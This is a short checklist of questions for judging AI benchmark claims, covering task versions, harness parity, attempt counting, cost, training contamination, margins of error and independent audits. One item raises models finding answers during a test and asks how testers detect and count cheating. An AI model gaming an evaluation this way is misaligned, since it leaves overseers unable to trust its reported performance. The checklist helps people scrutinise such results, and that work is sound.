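- which version of the benchmark the testers used, and whether they ran all the tasks
- whether the models being compared had the same harness, tools and instructions
- whether the figure is for one attempt, the best of several or success every time, and whether it includes partial credit
- how much time and money each attempt used, and at what effort setting
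- whether the model could have seen the answers in training or found them during the test
- how the testers looked for cheating, and how they counted it and any crashed attempts
- whether anyone independent has audited the tasks and the scoring
- whether the lead is larger than the margin of error
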